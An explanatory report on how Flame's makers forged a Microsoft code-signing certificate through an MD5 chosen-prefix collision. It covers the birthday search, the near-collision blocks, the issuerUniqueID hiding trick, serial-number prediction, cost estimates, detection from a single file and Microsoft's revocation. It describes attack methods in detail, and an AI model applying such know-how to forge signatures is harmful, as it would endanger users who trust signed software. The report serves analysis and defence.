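To sign code for Windows Vista and Windows 7, Flame's makers needed Microsoft's signature on a certificate without the critical Hydra extension. They copied the signature from a harmless certificate that Microsoft had signed and that had the same MD5 hash. An ordinary PC can now find two colliding pieces of data in a moment, but they usually differ only in a few meaningless bytes. It takes much more work to produce two readable certificates that collide but have different names, keys and extensions.

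### How MD5 works through a file

MD5 cuts a file into blocks of 64 bytes and processes them in order. As it goes, it keeps a running value of 128 bits, the intermediate hash value. This starts as a fixed public number, 0123456789abcdeffedcba9876543210 in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that uses the letters a to f for the values 10 to 15. A procedure called the compression function then combines the running value with each block:

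new intermediate hash value = Compress(old intermediate hash value, next block)

The value after the last block is the hash of the file. Before hashing, MD5 pads the file to a whole number of blocks with a 1 bit, some zeros and the length of the original file.

Inside the compression function, the 128 bits become four 32-bit numbers, called words, and the block becomes sixteen more, numbered 0 to 15. The function takes 64 steps. Each step makes one new word from the latest four and one word of the block:

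new word = w₄ + rotate(w₁ + f(w₄, w₃, w₂) + constant + block word)

Here w₄ is the newest of the four words and w₁ the oldest. The function f combines three of them bit by bit. Rotation shifts the 32 bits left, and bits that drop off the left end come back in on the right. Additions keep only 32 bits, so a sum of 2³² counts as 0. Each block word is used in four of the 64 steps. At the end, the compression function adds the old intermediate hash value, word by word, to the four latest words to get the new one.

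The result of each step depends only on the current intermediate hash value and the next block. Once two files reach the same intermediate hash value, their hash values therefore stay equal as long as the rest of their data is the same. The same is true of the toy hash function, which adds up digits and keeps the last digit of the sum. The beginnings 314 and 926 give running totals that end in 8 and 7. Appending a 3 to the first and a 4 to the second makes both totals end in 1. Any common ending then gives equal hashes. With 58 appended to both, 314358 and 926458 both have the hash 4. In MD5 the two files must also have the same length, because the padding includes the length.

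An attacker therefore only has to make the two intermediate hash values match once, and everything after that point can be ordinary data. Designers used this structure anyway because anyone who finds a collision in the whole hash function has also found one in the compression function, so they only need to make the compression function secure (Fillinger, 2013, *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware*). Cryptographers had found serious faults in MD5's compression function by 1993.

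### Collisions with the same beginning and with different ones

Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented the first real MD5 collision, a pair of different files with the same hash, in August 2004. The files have the same beginning, followed by two computed blocks. The first block differs slightly between the files, which makes their intermediate hash values differ. The second block also differs, in a way that cancels the difference in the hash values. Both files can then continue with the same ending and still have the same hash.

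Fillinger and Stevens write that nobody found a convincing way to abuse these collisions, because the files could differ only in a few random-looking bytes. Two certificates made this way would have the same name, dates and extensions, and only their keys could differ, since a key is the one part of a certificate that is supposed to look random.

In 2007, Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published the chosen-prefix collision, which removed this restriction. The attacker writes two beginnings, which can be completely different, and then computes a run of random-looking bytes for each so that the intermediate hash values match. In the toy example, 314 and 926 were the chosen beginnings, and 3 and 4 were the computed parts. The two certificates can therefore have different names as well as different keys.

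At first, chosen-prefix collisions were hard to use against a real certificate authority (CA). Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues report in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5* that the computed part typically took up eleven blocks. Hiding these in an RSA key required an 8,192-bit key, and CAs did not necessarily accept keys longer than 2,048 bits. The attacker also had to guess the certificate's serial number and dates correctly before starting the computation, because the CA fills them in and they come before the key.

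### The false certificate authority of 2008

Stevens, Alexander Sotirov and five others overcame both obstacles in 2008. They reduced the computed part to 96 bits and three blocks, and found a commercial CA whose serial numbers and dates they could predict. They requested an ordinary website certificate from that CA. The certificate that collided with it named a CA they had invented, and its basic constraints field marked the holder as a CA. Browsers would have trusted any website certificate that this false CA signed.

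In the website certificate, the computed bytes were inside the RSA key. In the false CA's certificate, the key and the important extensions came first, followed by the start of a "Netscape Comment", an extension that most software ignores. The comment contained the computed bytes and everything after them, including the website certificate's own extensions, one of which marked its holder as not a CA. The team called this comment the "tumor".

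The website's key also had to work, because the CA required proof that the requester held the private key. To compute that key, the team had to know the two prime numbers whose product is the main part of the public key. The collision had already fixed the first 1,840 of the product's 2,048 bits, so they needed two primes whose product began with those bits. A small example in decimal shows how they found them. If the product must begin with 62 and may end in any two digits, the team would divide 6299 by one prime after another until the quotient was also prime and the remainder was below 100. Dividing by 103 gives 61, which is prime, with a remainder of 16. Subtracting the remainder gives 6283, which is 61 × 103. It still begins with 62, because subtracting a number below 100 from 6299 changes only the last two digits.

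To prevent misuse of the certificate, the team kept its private key secret and chose dates that made it valid only on a computer whose clock was set back to August 2004.

### The search for a usable difference

Flame's makers followed the same general plan. The two certificates began differently, which left MD5 with two unrelated intermediate hash values, and the certificates had room for only four computed blocks after that. Four blocks can cancel only some differences between the two values, so the attackers first had to find a difference that they could cancel.

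They did this with a birthday search. The name comes from the fact that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because the group forms 253 pairs. Similarly, an attacker can add a few variable bytes to each beginning and compute a million intermediate hash values for each, which gives a trillion pairs to compare.

Making all 128 bits agree would take about 2⁶⁴ trials, but in Fillinger and Stevens's reconstruction, the attackers needed to match only 88 bits at minimum. These included all of the first and fourth words, up to a fixed offset in each. The sibling's first word had to be exactly 32 lower than the forged certificate's, and its fourth word exactly 480 higher. Certain groups of bits in the second and third words could differ because the later blocks could correct them. A match on 88 bits takes about 2⁴⁴ trials, roughly a million times fewer than a full match. The attackers'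 own search was probably stricter than this minimum and took more trials.

Storing 2⁴⁴ results would take hundreds of terabytes, so the 2008 team used a standard method that needs far less memory. The computer uses each result as the input for the next trial, forming a chain that ends when a result has a recognisable pattern. It stores only each chain's start, length and end. If two chains reach the same value, they are identical from then on and have the same end. The computer then recomputes both chains to find where they met. About half of these matches are useless, because both of the trials that gave the shared value used the same certificate's beginning. Flame's makers presumably did something similar, but the forged certificate contains only the result of their search.

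### How four blocks cancelled the difference

The attackers next computed four near-collision blocks, each in two versions, one for each certificate. Each block removed part of the difference between the two certificates' intermediate hash values. They were the ninth to twelfth blocks of the signed data. Fillinger and Stevens printed the intermediate hash values for both certificates, which Stevens had recovered by calculating backwards from the forged one. The table shows each value as four words in hexadecimal.

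| Point in the calculation | Forged certificate | Sibling certificate | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | a262d013 6907c960 bb84d9d7 3b74732e | 8262d013 65179fa0 9bd4c9cf 1b76732e | 4 |
| After block 1 | 63fc3d45 3bdacbc8 826faa39 cc7df2cc | 43fc3dc5 395c9d8a 62719ab3 ac7ff24e | 4 |
| After block 2 | 7aeea241 ddd49e30 b9ce4dab 4b8e0ff4 | 7aeea241 fc1490ef b9ce4daa 4b8e0ff4 | 2 |
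| After block 3 | ac3aa31b d79e7f3a 9b34ec0a 850e3940 | ac3aa39b ee607f3c 9bf6eb8c 851039c2 | 4 |
| After block 4 | Same value in both | Same value in both | 0 |

The two versions of each block differ in only three of their sixteen words. Words 4 and 14 differ by 2³¹, and word 11 differs by 2¹⁵. In the first block, word 4 is 72877125 in the forged certificate and 728771a5 in the sibling. The sibling's word 11 is higher in blocks 1 and 3 and lower in blocks 2 and 4. Over all four blocks, only 13 of the 256 bytes differ.

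These are the same differences that Wang used in 2004. They suit MD5's arithmetic because a difference of 2³¹ changes only the top bit of a word, and two such differences add up to 2³², which counts as 0. The attackers arranged for the two calculations to have identical working values halfway through the 64 steps. Counting steps from 0, message word 11 introduces its difference of 2¹⁵ in step 34, where a rotation by 16 places moves it to the top bit. In step 35, f passes this difference on, and message word 14's own difference of 2³¹ cancels it. Message word 4 cancels the difference from f in the same way in step 37. The difference between the two calculations stays at exactly 2³¹ until about step 60, when message words 4 and 11 are used for the last time.

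The attackers could control the first sixteen steps almost completely, because each uses a new word of the block. After that they had to try many candidate blocks until one behaved as planned. In the last few steps they also needed extra differences that suited their pair of certificates. They could get these because the same numerical difference can change one bit or many. In binary, adding 1 to 6 (0110) gives 7 (0111) and changes one bit, while adding 1 to 7 gives 8 (1000) and changes all four. According to Fillinger and Stevens, the attackers used longer runs of changed bits near the end of each block to create the differences they wanted.

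The compression function finishes by adding the old intermediate hash value to its result. Any old difference therefore carries over, and the block adds its own contribution to it. For the first word, the numbers are simple enough to follow:

| Block | What the block adds to the difference | Difference afterwards (sibling minus forged) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | −32 |
| 1 | 2³¹ | 2³¹ − 32 |
| 2 | 2³¹ + 32 | 2³², which counts as 0 |
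| 3 | 2³¹ | 2³¹ |
| 4 | 2³¹ | 2³², which counts as 0 |

The first table shows the starting difference. MD5 writes the least significant pair of digits first, and the first words begin with a2 and 82, which are 162 and 130 in decimal.

The difference shrank unevenly, with all four words differing again after block 3. Fillinger and Stevens explain this by treating the blocks as two pairs. Blocks 1 and 2 removed the differences in the first and fourth words and reduced the difference in the third to 2²⁴, but changed the second word more or less at random. Written as a sum of signed powers of two, the second word's difference had six terms before block 1 and seven after block 2. Blocks 3 and 4 then removed that difference and the remaining 2²⁴.

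Stevens had assumed in 2013 that each block aimed at one particular difference, which would have required more computation. The later explanation fits the numbers better, because an attacker aiming at a particular difference in the second word would hardly have made that difference more complicated. But that explanation is reconstructed from a single collision, and Fillinger and Stevens say they preferred the simplest one that fitted, so the attackers' actual rules may have been different.

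Microsoft wrote that the attacker could apply the 2008 collision algorithm, but the blocks show that Flame's makers used their own variant of the chosen-prefix collision, with Wang's older differences. The 2008 team's blocks differed only in word 11, and the team created the final differences in another way.

### The two certificates side by side

Sotirov also worked out how Flame's makers had fitted the computed blocks into the certificates. He presented preliminary findings in New York on 9 June 2012, less than two weeks after Flame became public, according to *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* (2012) from Trail of Bits, the security company he co-founded.

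Each field in a certificate starts with a code for its type and a number giving its length, which lets software skip fields it does not need. The optional field issuerUniqueID, which comes directly after the public key and before the extensions, was meant to distinguish issuers with the same name. It is obsolete, and Microsoft's software ignores it. The attackers ended the first part of the forged certificate with this field and gave it a length that covered all the remaining signed data.

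The layouts of the two certificates are as follows, from start to finish:

| Sibling certificate, which Microsoft signed | Forged certificate, which Microsoft never saw |
|---|---|
| Serial number and dates that Microsoft filled in | Serial number and dates that the attackers chose |
| Name "Terminal Services LS" | Name "MS" |
| First part of a long RSA key | Complete 2,048-bit RSA key, then the start of issuerUniqueID |
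| Four computed blocks, as part of the key | Four computed blocks, inside issuerUniqueID |
| End of the key | The same bytes, inside issuerUniqueID |
| Extensions, including Hydra | The same bytes, inside issuerUniqueID |
| Microsoft's signature | The same signature |

The forged certificate and its sibling had to have equally long beginnings, and the forged one's had to hold a complete key, which left room for only four collision blocks. Fillinger, following Sotirov, gives the length of the sibling's key as 4,072 bits, almost twice that of the 2008 website key. But nearly half of it came before the collision, because the forged certificate was still using that space for its own key.

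The attackers generated an ordinary key pair for the forged certificate in advance and later used its private key to sign Flame's downloader. They needed the sibling's key only to get the sibling issued. If the licensing service required proof that they held the sibling's private key, as the commercial CA did, they must also have found primes whose product contains the computed bytes.

### What Microsoft found in the "MS" certificate

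Microsoft's investigators first examined the certificate with certutil, a Windows tool that prints a certificate's contents. They were surprised that the output listed 0 extensions, because every certificate from the licensing service should have had several, including Hydra. The output also showed an issuerUniqueID field filled with what looked like random data.

Microsoft published the output in full. The field is 887 bytes long, and its parts match the layout in the table:

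| Length | What the bytes are | What they were in the sibling |
|---|---|---|
| 11 bytes | Bytes from the birthday search | Different bytes, inside the key |
| 256 bytes | The four computed blocks | Slightly different versions, inside the key |
| 9 bytes | Copy of the sibling's data | The end of the key's main number |
| 5 bytes | Copy of the sibling's data | The key's exponent, 65,537 |
| 606 bytes | Copy of the sibling's data | Five extensions |

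The last 606 bytes are correctly formatted as a list of extensions. They contain the web addresses where a computer could have looked for revoked certificates and for the issuer's certificate. The last extension is Hydra, which the three bytes 01 01 ff mark as critical. If this list had followed the public key directly, Vista and Windows 7 would have rejected the certificate. But software reads the type and length of issuerUniqueID, skips 887 bytes and reaches the end of the signed data without finding any extensions. The forged certificate could still sign code because it inherited that permission from the CAs above it.

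The attackers had to predict exactly everything in the sibling certificate that came before the computed blocks, including the serial number and the dates. Once the two intermediate hash values matched, any ending the certificates shared would keep them matching, so the attackers could wait for the sibling and copy its extensions and signature into the forged certificate. They only had to know the length of the extensions in advance, because it determined the length of issuerUniqueID, and they wrote that length into the forged beginning. Microsoft's statement that an attacker has to "predict completely the certificate content" that the CA will sign is therefore stricter than necessary.

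### Which parts of the sibling are certain

Nobody outside the attack has produced the sibling certificate, and Fillinger and Stevens still described it as lost in 2015. But much of its content is known exactly. The forged certificate contains the last nine bytes of the sibling's key, the key's exponent, and the sibling's extensions and signature, because the attackers had to copy them unchanged. The four blocks differ between the two certificates, but Stevens recovered the sibling's versions by trying the few differences known to work in MD5. The recovered blocks are almost certainly correct, because they bring the two calculations to exactly the same value, which is practically impossible by chance. Together, the blocks and the nine bytes make up slightly more than half of the sibling's key.

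The calculation cannot go back past the first computed block. It gives the sibling's intermediate hash value there, 8262d013 65179fa0 9bd4c9cf 1b76732e, but a huge number of different beginnings would lead to the same value.

Investigators therefore had to infer the sibling's name, serial number, dates and key length. The name is the most certain of these, since Sotirov's analysis, which Fillinger follows, gives "Terminal Services LS" as the name on a licence server's certificate. The hidden extensions also leave little doubt that the sibling was an ordinary licence certificate. The serial number and dates are less certain. The forged certificate has serial number 7038 and is valid from 19 February 2010 to 19 February 2012, but these details are not direct evidence of the sibling's, because the attackers could write whatever they liked there. If the sibling ever turned up, it would be easy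 to check, because its signed part would have the same MD5 hash as the signed part of the "MS" certificate, and the signature in Microsoft's published output would be valid for it.

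## Timing, computing cost and what they show about the attackers

The sibling certificate's serial number and dates came before the computed blocks in the certificate, so Flame's makers had to predict them before computing the collision. If Microsoft's server had assigned a serial number even one off from their prediction, the collision would have failed and they would have had to start again with a new guess.

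### What a serial number contained

By default, Microsoft's certificate server creates ten-byte serial numbers. The first four bytes are the server's tick count, the number of milliseconds since it started (Podāns, 2020, *ADCS certificate serial number generation algorithms*). The next two are an index for the CA's own certificate, and the last four are a request number that goes up by one with each request. Sotirov found three licence certificates from 2010 and 2011 in copies of Windows registries that people had put online.

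| Issued (GMT) | Serial number | Time since the server started | Request number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2010, 19:21:36 | 14515b02 0000 00000008 | 3.9 days | 8 |
| 19 July 2010, 13:41:52 | 33f359ca 0000 000525e0 | 10.1 days | 337,376 |
| 9 January 2011, 20:48:22 | 47670439 0000 000ea2e3 | 13.9 days | 959,203 |

In the first row, 14515b02 is 340,876,034 in decimal. That many milliseconds is about 3.9 days, so the server had been running for at least that long. It could have been running longer, because the server always sets the top bit of the serial number to 0, which can hide another 24.9 days, and the count restarts from 0 every 49.7 days. Neither affects an attacker, who only has to work out the next serial number from the last one.

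Microsoft's *3.2.1.4.2.1.4.6.1 Default Serial Numbers*, part of a specification, describes the first four bytes as the output of a pseudo-random number generator rather than a clock. Ryan, on his blog Unmitigated Risk, also thought the serial number of the licence certificate he examined looked random, though a single tick count would look random too. The first row supports Podāns. Counting back 3.9 days gives 19 February 2010, and the licence certificates from this CA all expired exactly two years later, on 19 February 2012. A random number would have had about a one in 25 chance of pointing to that day.

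### Predicting the next one

The attackers could read both the tick count and the request number from a single licence certificate. Suppose they had received the July certificate and wanted the sibling exactly three days later. Three days are 259,200,000 milliseconds, so the tick count would rise from 33f359ca to 43666dca. The request number is harder to predict because other customers' requests also raise it. It rose by 337,368 in the 145.8 days between February and July, or about 2,300 a day, and by about 3,600 a day between July and January. At those rates, other customers would have made roughly 7,000 to 11,000 requests in the three days.

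The attackers could raise the counter by requesting certificates but could not lower it, so they had to choose a number higher than they expected it to reach on its own. They might have chosen 350,000, which makes the full serial number 43666dca 0000 00055730. Shortly before the planned moment, they would have requested enough certificates to bring the counter to 349,999. At the slower rate, somebody made a request every 37 seconds on average. If requests arrive at random, there is about a 97 percent chance that no other customer makes one during the last second.

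These rates are rough because they average over nights and weekends and count all requests, including any the server refused. Every CA at this level had the same name, so the three certificates may also come from different servers with separate counters. In that case, the differences between their request numbers would not give a rate. The attackers did not need these averages, because they could request a certificate whenever they wanted to know the current request number.

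### One millisecond instead of one second

The team that created a false CA in 2008 had an easier target than Flame's attackers did. According to *MD5 considered harmful today*, a summary of that work, the commercial CA reliably issued certificates six seconds after a request and numbered them in sequence. The team guessed the serial number three days ahead and bought certificates to move the counter to the right place. The certificate's start time was precise only to the second, which gave them a one-second window.

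Flame's makers had to match the start time as well, but the tick count left them a window of one millisecond. They could choose when to send a request but had little control over how long it took to cross the internet or waited at a busy server. If that delay varied evenly over 50 milliseconds, one attempt in 50 would succeed. A computer close to Microsoft's server would have improved the odds, and Sotirov wondered whether the attackers had one.

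The attackers could not reuse the blocks from a failed attempt, because those blocks worked only for a certificate issued at one particular moment. A failed attempt would also have left Microsoft with a genuine licence certificate whose key was about eight times as long as the one in Ryan's example.

### What the attempts cost

Sotirov gave the first estimate of the computing cost in a June 2012 talk. Goodin (2012), in *Flame's crypto attack may have needed $200,000 worth of compute power*, reported that the 2008 attack had taken four tries and would have cost about $20,000 on Amazon's rented computers. Flame's makers probably needed many more tries, and Sotirov thought $200,000 was the likely maximum. Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says* gave a higher range from the same talk, 10 to 100 times the 2008 cost, or $200,000 to $2 million. At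 the 2008 rate of $5,000 a try, $200,000 would pay for 40 tries and $2 million for 400.

Both versions assume that each try cost the same as in 2008. Stevens told Computerwoche that he agreed about the millisecond timing and that it would have raised the cost significantly. He rejected the dollar figures because nobody yet knew how fast Flame's collision method was, though he expected it to be slower than the public one.

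Fillinger and Stevens later worked out the cost of a single collision. They measured it in runs of MD5's compression function:

| Method | Runs of the compression function | Compared with the best fit for Flame |
|---|---|---|
| Public method from 2009, with four blocks | 2^44.55, about 26 trillion | 27 times cheaper |
| Flame, lowest cost consistent with the reconstruction | 2^46.6, about 107 trillion | 6.5 times cheaper |
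| Flame, best fit to the recovered blocks | 2^49.3, about 690 trillion | |
| Birthday search for a complete match, without near-collision blocks | 2^64.85, about 33 billion billion | 48,000 times dearer |

Most of the computing for Flame's attack went into the birthday search. Matching the minimum of 88 bits takes about 2^44.8 runs, including the work lost to useless matches. The recovered blocks corrected fewer bits than blocks of this kind could, so in the best fit the search had to match nine more bits. Each extra bit multiplies the work by the square root of 2, so nine multiply it by about 23, to 2^49.3. The four near-collision blocks together took less than a hundredth of that. Reaching the minimum of 2^46.6 requires more work on the blocks and less on the search.

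Fillinger and Stevens put the best fit at about 40,000 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). If each attempt had to finish in three days, the attackers needed about 560 cores, which Fillinger and Stevens considered within reach of an academic research group. Sotirov's assumption of $5,000 per attempt seems reasonable, since it works out at 12.5 cents per core-hour, a believable price for rented computing in 2012.

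The number of attempts is still a guess. The downloader's signing date is 28 December 2010, about ten months after the licensing CA seems to have started work. In that time, 560 cores could have made about 100 three-day attempts, one after another. Forty attempts would have fit easily, but 400 would have needed about four times as many cores. A state could have afforded either.

A complete match would have needed 2^64.85 runs, which suggests an upper limit on the attackers' computing power. An anonymous reviewer of the paper pointed out that attackers who could do that many runs would not have needed a new collision method. Finishing the search in three days would have taken about 27 million of the same cores. The limit is reasonable, though a state with enormous computing power might still have preferred the method that needed less computation so that it could use its machines for something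 else.

MD5 collisions became very cheap for an attacker with no deadline and plenty of room in the file. In 2014 a researcher named McHugh used HashClash, the public tool based on Stevens's work, to give two different pictures the same MD5 hash. The security company Bitdefender reported that this took ten hours on a rented graphics processor and cost 65 cents plus tax. The Register's *Crypto collision used to hijack Windows Update goes mainstream* (2014) compared it to Flame's attack, but only the method was similar. Unlike Flame's attackers, McHugh did not have to fit the collision into four blocks or predict a serial number.

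### How skilled the attackers were

Early assessments rated the attackers' skill very highly. Stevens and Cramer (2012), in *CWI cryptanalyst discovers new cryptographic attack variant in Flame spy malware*, wrote that the design "required world-class cryptanalysis". The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted in Network Computing's *Flame Malware Tapped World Class Crypto*, could not think of another case outside espionage and war in which attackers had used unpublished cryptanalysis. He took this as further evidence that a large state was responsible, but he would also have expected intelligence agencies to be reluctant to expose a new technique by putting it in malware.

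Three years later, Fillinger and Stevens still thought the attack required significant expertise, but they found no sign of techniques better than the published ones, and several parts of it were worse. One was the plan for how the differences between the two calculations should develop in each near-collision block. Such a plan imposes conditions on individual bits, and more conditions leave less freedom in choosing the block. In his earlier paper, Stevens counted 328 conditions over the first 24 steps of the plan for Flame's first block. HashClash found a replacement with 266 and could produce plans with about 276 in 15 seconds on an ordinary PC.

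The attackers also made only partial use of tunnels, a technique published in 2006. A tunnel lets the attacker change certain bits of a block without disturbing the early steps of the calculation, so each usable bit doubles the number of candidates with almost no extra computation. In Flame's first block, the most important tunnel had 7 usable bits, which give 128 candidates. The attackers' plan for the block would have allowed 17 bits, or 131,072 candidates. Chance alone would have provided about four bits, so the attackers clearly knew the technique.

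An attack that needs more MD5 runs isn't always slower. The birthday search runs very efficiently on graphics processors, and Stevens thought Flame's block search would also suit them, though his own would not. Attackers with many such processors could have finished sooner than the MD5 counts in the table suggest. But hardware doesn't explain the wasteful plans, since better ones take almost no computing to find.

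The two assessments are compatible. In 2012 Stevens was impressed that somebody had developed an unpublished variant of his attack, which very few people could have done. The later analysis found that the variant was less efficient than the best public work. Flame's makers were probably expert cryptanalysts who stopped improving their method once it worked in a reasonable time.

### Why they did not use the public tool

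Flame's makers used their own attack, although HashClash had been available since June 2009 and most cryptographers expected to find that they had used it. Stevens guessed that they began developing their attack after the first chosen-prefix collision in 2007 but before HashClash's release. This seems the most likely explanation, because a team with a working program would have had little reason to replace it, especially if it suited the team's hardware.

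Secrecy is a weaker explanation. An agency might have held back its best techniques to keep anyone from learning them from the certificate. But Fillinger and Stevens point out that no public method existed then for recovering a collision attack from one of the two files, so the attackers had little reason to expect such an analysis. If they were worried anyway, using HashClash would have been a better disguise, because it would have revealed nothing about their own abilities.

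### How firm the date of February 2010 is

The February 2010 date is the start of the "MS" certificate's validity period, which the attackers set themselves. Stevens acknowledged that it could be false, but argued that nobody would go to this trouble for a certificate that became valid only in the distant future. The attackers therefore probably did not obtain the signature long before February 2010, but they could have obtained it months afterwards.

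The forged certificate and the ordinary licence certificates probably expired on the same day. Microsoft (2012) lists the forged certificate as valid from 2:48 pm on 19 February 2010 to 2:48 pm on 19 February 2012. Ryan thought it odd that his licence certificate was valid for 257 days. If it also expired on 19 February 2012, Microsoft issued it on 7 June 2011, and 257 days was the time left until that date. Most likely, the CA's own certificate ran for the same two years and the attackers copied its dates to make the forged one last as long as possible.

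The serial numbers are also evidence against 19 February as the day of the signature. According to the first row of the table, the server started at 20:40 GMT that day. The printed time of 2:48 p.m. was 22:48 GMT if Microsoft used Pacific time. Nobody could have spent three days computing a collision around a tick count that had started two hours earlier. By 23 February the server had received only eight requests. This reasoning fails if the sibling came from another server with the same name, or if the missing top bit hides an earlier start.

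The latest date, late December 2010, comes from the signing date that McAfee found in the downloader. That date could also be false, like the 1990s dates on Flame's other files, but such a recent date would have hidden little. The attackers therefore most likely obtained Microsoft's signature between late February and late December 2010. The only limit they could not have faked is May 2012, when researchers made Flame public.

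## How the forgery was found, revoked and repaired

The forgery went unseen for somewhere between 17 and 27 months, depending on when in 2010 Flame's makers obtained Microsoft's signature.

The "MS" certificate was not in Microsoft's records, because Microsoft had never issued it. The records presumably contained the sibling certificate and certificates from any failed attempts, but these looked like licence certificates with unusually long keys, among hundreds of thousands of others.

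The valid signature helped Flame on victims' computers. *Microsoft vs. Flame* (2012), a post by the security company Qualys, warned that other malware authors would copy the technique because a Microsoft signature helps a program get past antivirus engines. Flame also avoided detection by not starting MUNCH on machines with certain security programs, where someone might have looked more closely. Stevens thinks the careful choice of targets is one reason Flame escaped discovery for so long.

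The forged certificate's two-letter name and missing extensions would have puzzled anyone who knew Microsoft's licence certificates. But Windows checked only whether the chain was valid, and few people open a certificate that their computer has already accepted.

### Recognising a collision from one file

On 3 June 2012 Microsoft said only that attackers had exploited "an older cryptography algorithm". Stevens immediately suspected a chosen-prefix collision on MD5. Proving a collision normally means showing both files and comparing their hashes, but the sibling certificate was missing. Stevens had a program from 2008 that needs only one of the files, and he ran it on a copy of the "MS" certificate he had obtained privately. He published the method in 2013.

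The method works because attackers have few choices. Cryptographers have found only a small number of differences between two blocks that lead to an affordable MD5 collision. In all the published attacks, there is also a step in the middle of the calculation where the two sets of working values either agree completely or differ by exactly 2³¹ in each of the four words. The program can therefore guess both differences and calculate the missing half. It does the following for each 64-byte block of the file:

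1. Run the compression function on the block as usual. Keep the four working words from one of the middle steps, usually step 44, and the new intermediate hash value.
2. Guess how the sibling's block differs, and apply that difference to get the sibling's block.
3. Guess whether the sibling's working words at the middle step are the same or differ by 2³¹, and calculate them.
4. Starting from those words, run the sibling's calculation forwards to the last step and backwards to the first. The backward run gives the sibling's old intermediate hash value.
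5. Add the old value to the final working words, as MD5 does, to get the sibling's new intermediate hash value. If it equals the one from the real file, the block completes a collision. If not, try the next guess.

The backward run is possible because anyone who knows the block can undo each step of MD5 by solving its formula for the oldest word, w₁:

w₁ = rotate back(new word − w₄) − f(w₄, w₃, w₂) − constant − block word

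For Flame's fourth computed block, the correct guess is that the sibling's block differs by 2³¹ in words 4 and 14 and is 2¹⁵ lower in word 11, and that all four working words differ by 2³¹ at step 44. Computing backwards from step 44 gives the sibling's intermediate hash value before the block, ac3aa39b ee607f3c 9bf6eb8c 851039c2. Computing forwards gives a final value identical to the forged certificate's. The same procedure can then test which guess for block 3 leads to the sibling's value before block 4, and so on back to the first computed block.

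### Cost, false alarms and use

Stevens listed 222 combinations of guesses for MD5. Of these, 126 cover blocks that differ only in word 11, as in his own team's attacks. Wang's differences, which Flame used, account for four, because word 11 can be higher or lower and the working words can agree or differ. Checking each combination takes about as much computation as hashing once. Adding the ordinary hash and one special check brings the total to about 224 times the computation of MD5 alone.

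The check takes little computation for a certificate. The signed part of "MS" fills 22 blocks, so checking it needs about 5,000 runs of the compression function, whereas the best estimate for making the collision is 690 trillion. Stevens's program took 0.03 seconds to find all four near-collision blocks and reconstruct how the differences had developed in each. The extra time matters more for large files, since a file that takes two seconds to hash would take about seven and a half minutes to check.

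False alarms are practically impossible. If a block is not part of a collision, each guess produces an essentially random 128-bit value, which matches the real one with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. With 222 guesses, the chance of a false alarm is about one in 1.5 × 10³⁶. This figure is a conjecture because it assumes that MD5 scrambles wrong guesses thoroughly, and Stevens remarks that a higher rate might indicate an unknown weakness in MD5.

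The special check deals with an exception to this. Cryptographers had known since 1993 that two intermediate hash values that differ by 2³¹ in every word can lead to the same result even when the two blocks are identical. About one in 2⁴⁸ innocent blocks passes the test for this by chance, which is too often, so the program reports a block that passes only if the block before it also fits a known attack.

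The method can miss an attack that uses differences missing from the list, although new ones are easy to add. Flame's makers built their blocks in an unpublished way, but the differences they used had been public since 2004. A program from 2008 could therefore have exposed the forgery on the day they made it, if anyone had run it on the certificate. The check could not have caught the simpler attack on older Windows versions, which needed no collision.

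When the check detects an attack, software that verifies signatures can warn the user and reject the signature. Alternatively, the hash function can deliberately return a different hash, so that the signature fails without any change to the rest of the program. The check suits verifiers that must keep accepting old signatures. A CA that issues new certificates is better off no longer using MD5.

Stevens also adapted the method to SHA-1, the hash function that replaced MD5 in much software. The SHA-1 version needs 14 guesses and takes about 15 times as much computation as the hash itself. It is the version in wide use. Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, has included such a check in its SHA-1 code since 2017.

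### What Microsoft did, in order

Microsoft issued Security Advisory 2718704 six days after Kaspersky announced Flame. The repairs took until 2014:

| Date | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2012 | Sent out an update that moved three licensing CA certificates to Windows' untrusted store, and stopped the licensing service from issuing certificates that could sign code |
| 6 June 2012 | Explained the collision and began to harden Windows Update |
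| 8 June 2012 | Released a hardened version of its software for company update servers |
| 12 June 2012 | Gave Windows Vista and Windows 7 a daily automatic check for newly distrusted certificates |
| 10 July 2012 | Distrusted further CAs of its own |
| August 2012 | Made Windows reject RSA keys shorter than 1,024 bits |
| 13 August 2013 | Offered an optional update that rejects most MD5 certificates |
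| 11 February 2014 | Sent that update out automatically |

Two of the three certificates distrusted on 3 June belonged to the "Microsoft Enforced Licensing Intermediate PCA", the CA near the top of Flame's chain. The third belonged to a registration authority CA that descended from a different root, so the licensing service had branches under two Microsoft roots. Microsoft (2012) said in the advisory that this second CA had issued certificates with weak cryptography, but did not connect it to the attacks.

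The update revoked trust in every past and present CA in the licensing hierarchy, which Microsoft called the fastest way to protect the largest number of customers. It was also the safest, because blocking only the forged "MS" certificate would have left Flame's makers free to use any other forged certificates they had, and older Windows versions would still have accepted code signed with an ordinary licence certificate. The licences that let customers' employees connect to their servers kept working.

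### Why ordinary revocation could not do it

Even if Microsoft had put the "MS" certificate's serial number on a revocation list, Windows would not have known where to find the list, because the address copied from the sibling certificate was in the issuerUniqueID field, which Windows skips.

A working address for the revocation list might not have helped much either, because a man in the middle can block the request. If the software gets no answer and accepts the certificate anyway, it is no safer than software that never checks.

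The forged certificate expired on 19 February 2012, more than three months before Microsoft acted. But Windows can still accept a program after its certificate expires if a trusted time stamp shows that it was signed before then.

Microsoft therefore had to change the list of untrusted certificates on each computer. According to Microsoft's *Certificate Trust List update and the June 2012 bulletins* (2012), this had previously required a manual update. On 12 June, Microsoft introduced a daily check that downloads a signed list of distrusted certificates from a trusted party, so it no longer has to release an update each time. Microsoft warned that computers without an internet connection do not benefit, and their administrators still have to install such changes by hand.

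### Repairing the channel through itself

Microsoft delivered the fix through Windows Update, the service Flame had impersonated. In *Microsoft Emergency Bulletin*, a post for the SANS Technology Institute, Ullrich noted that Microsoft had not said whether the bad certificates could be used to fake the patch itself. Microsoft's explanation three days later implies that they could. An update client without the patch accepted any package signed with a Microsoft certificate, so a man-in-the-middle attacker could have substituted his own file. He could also have blocked the real patch to keep the victim vulnerable.

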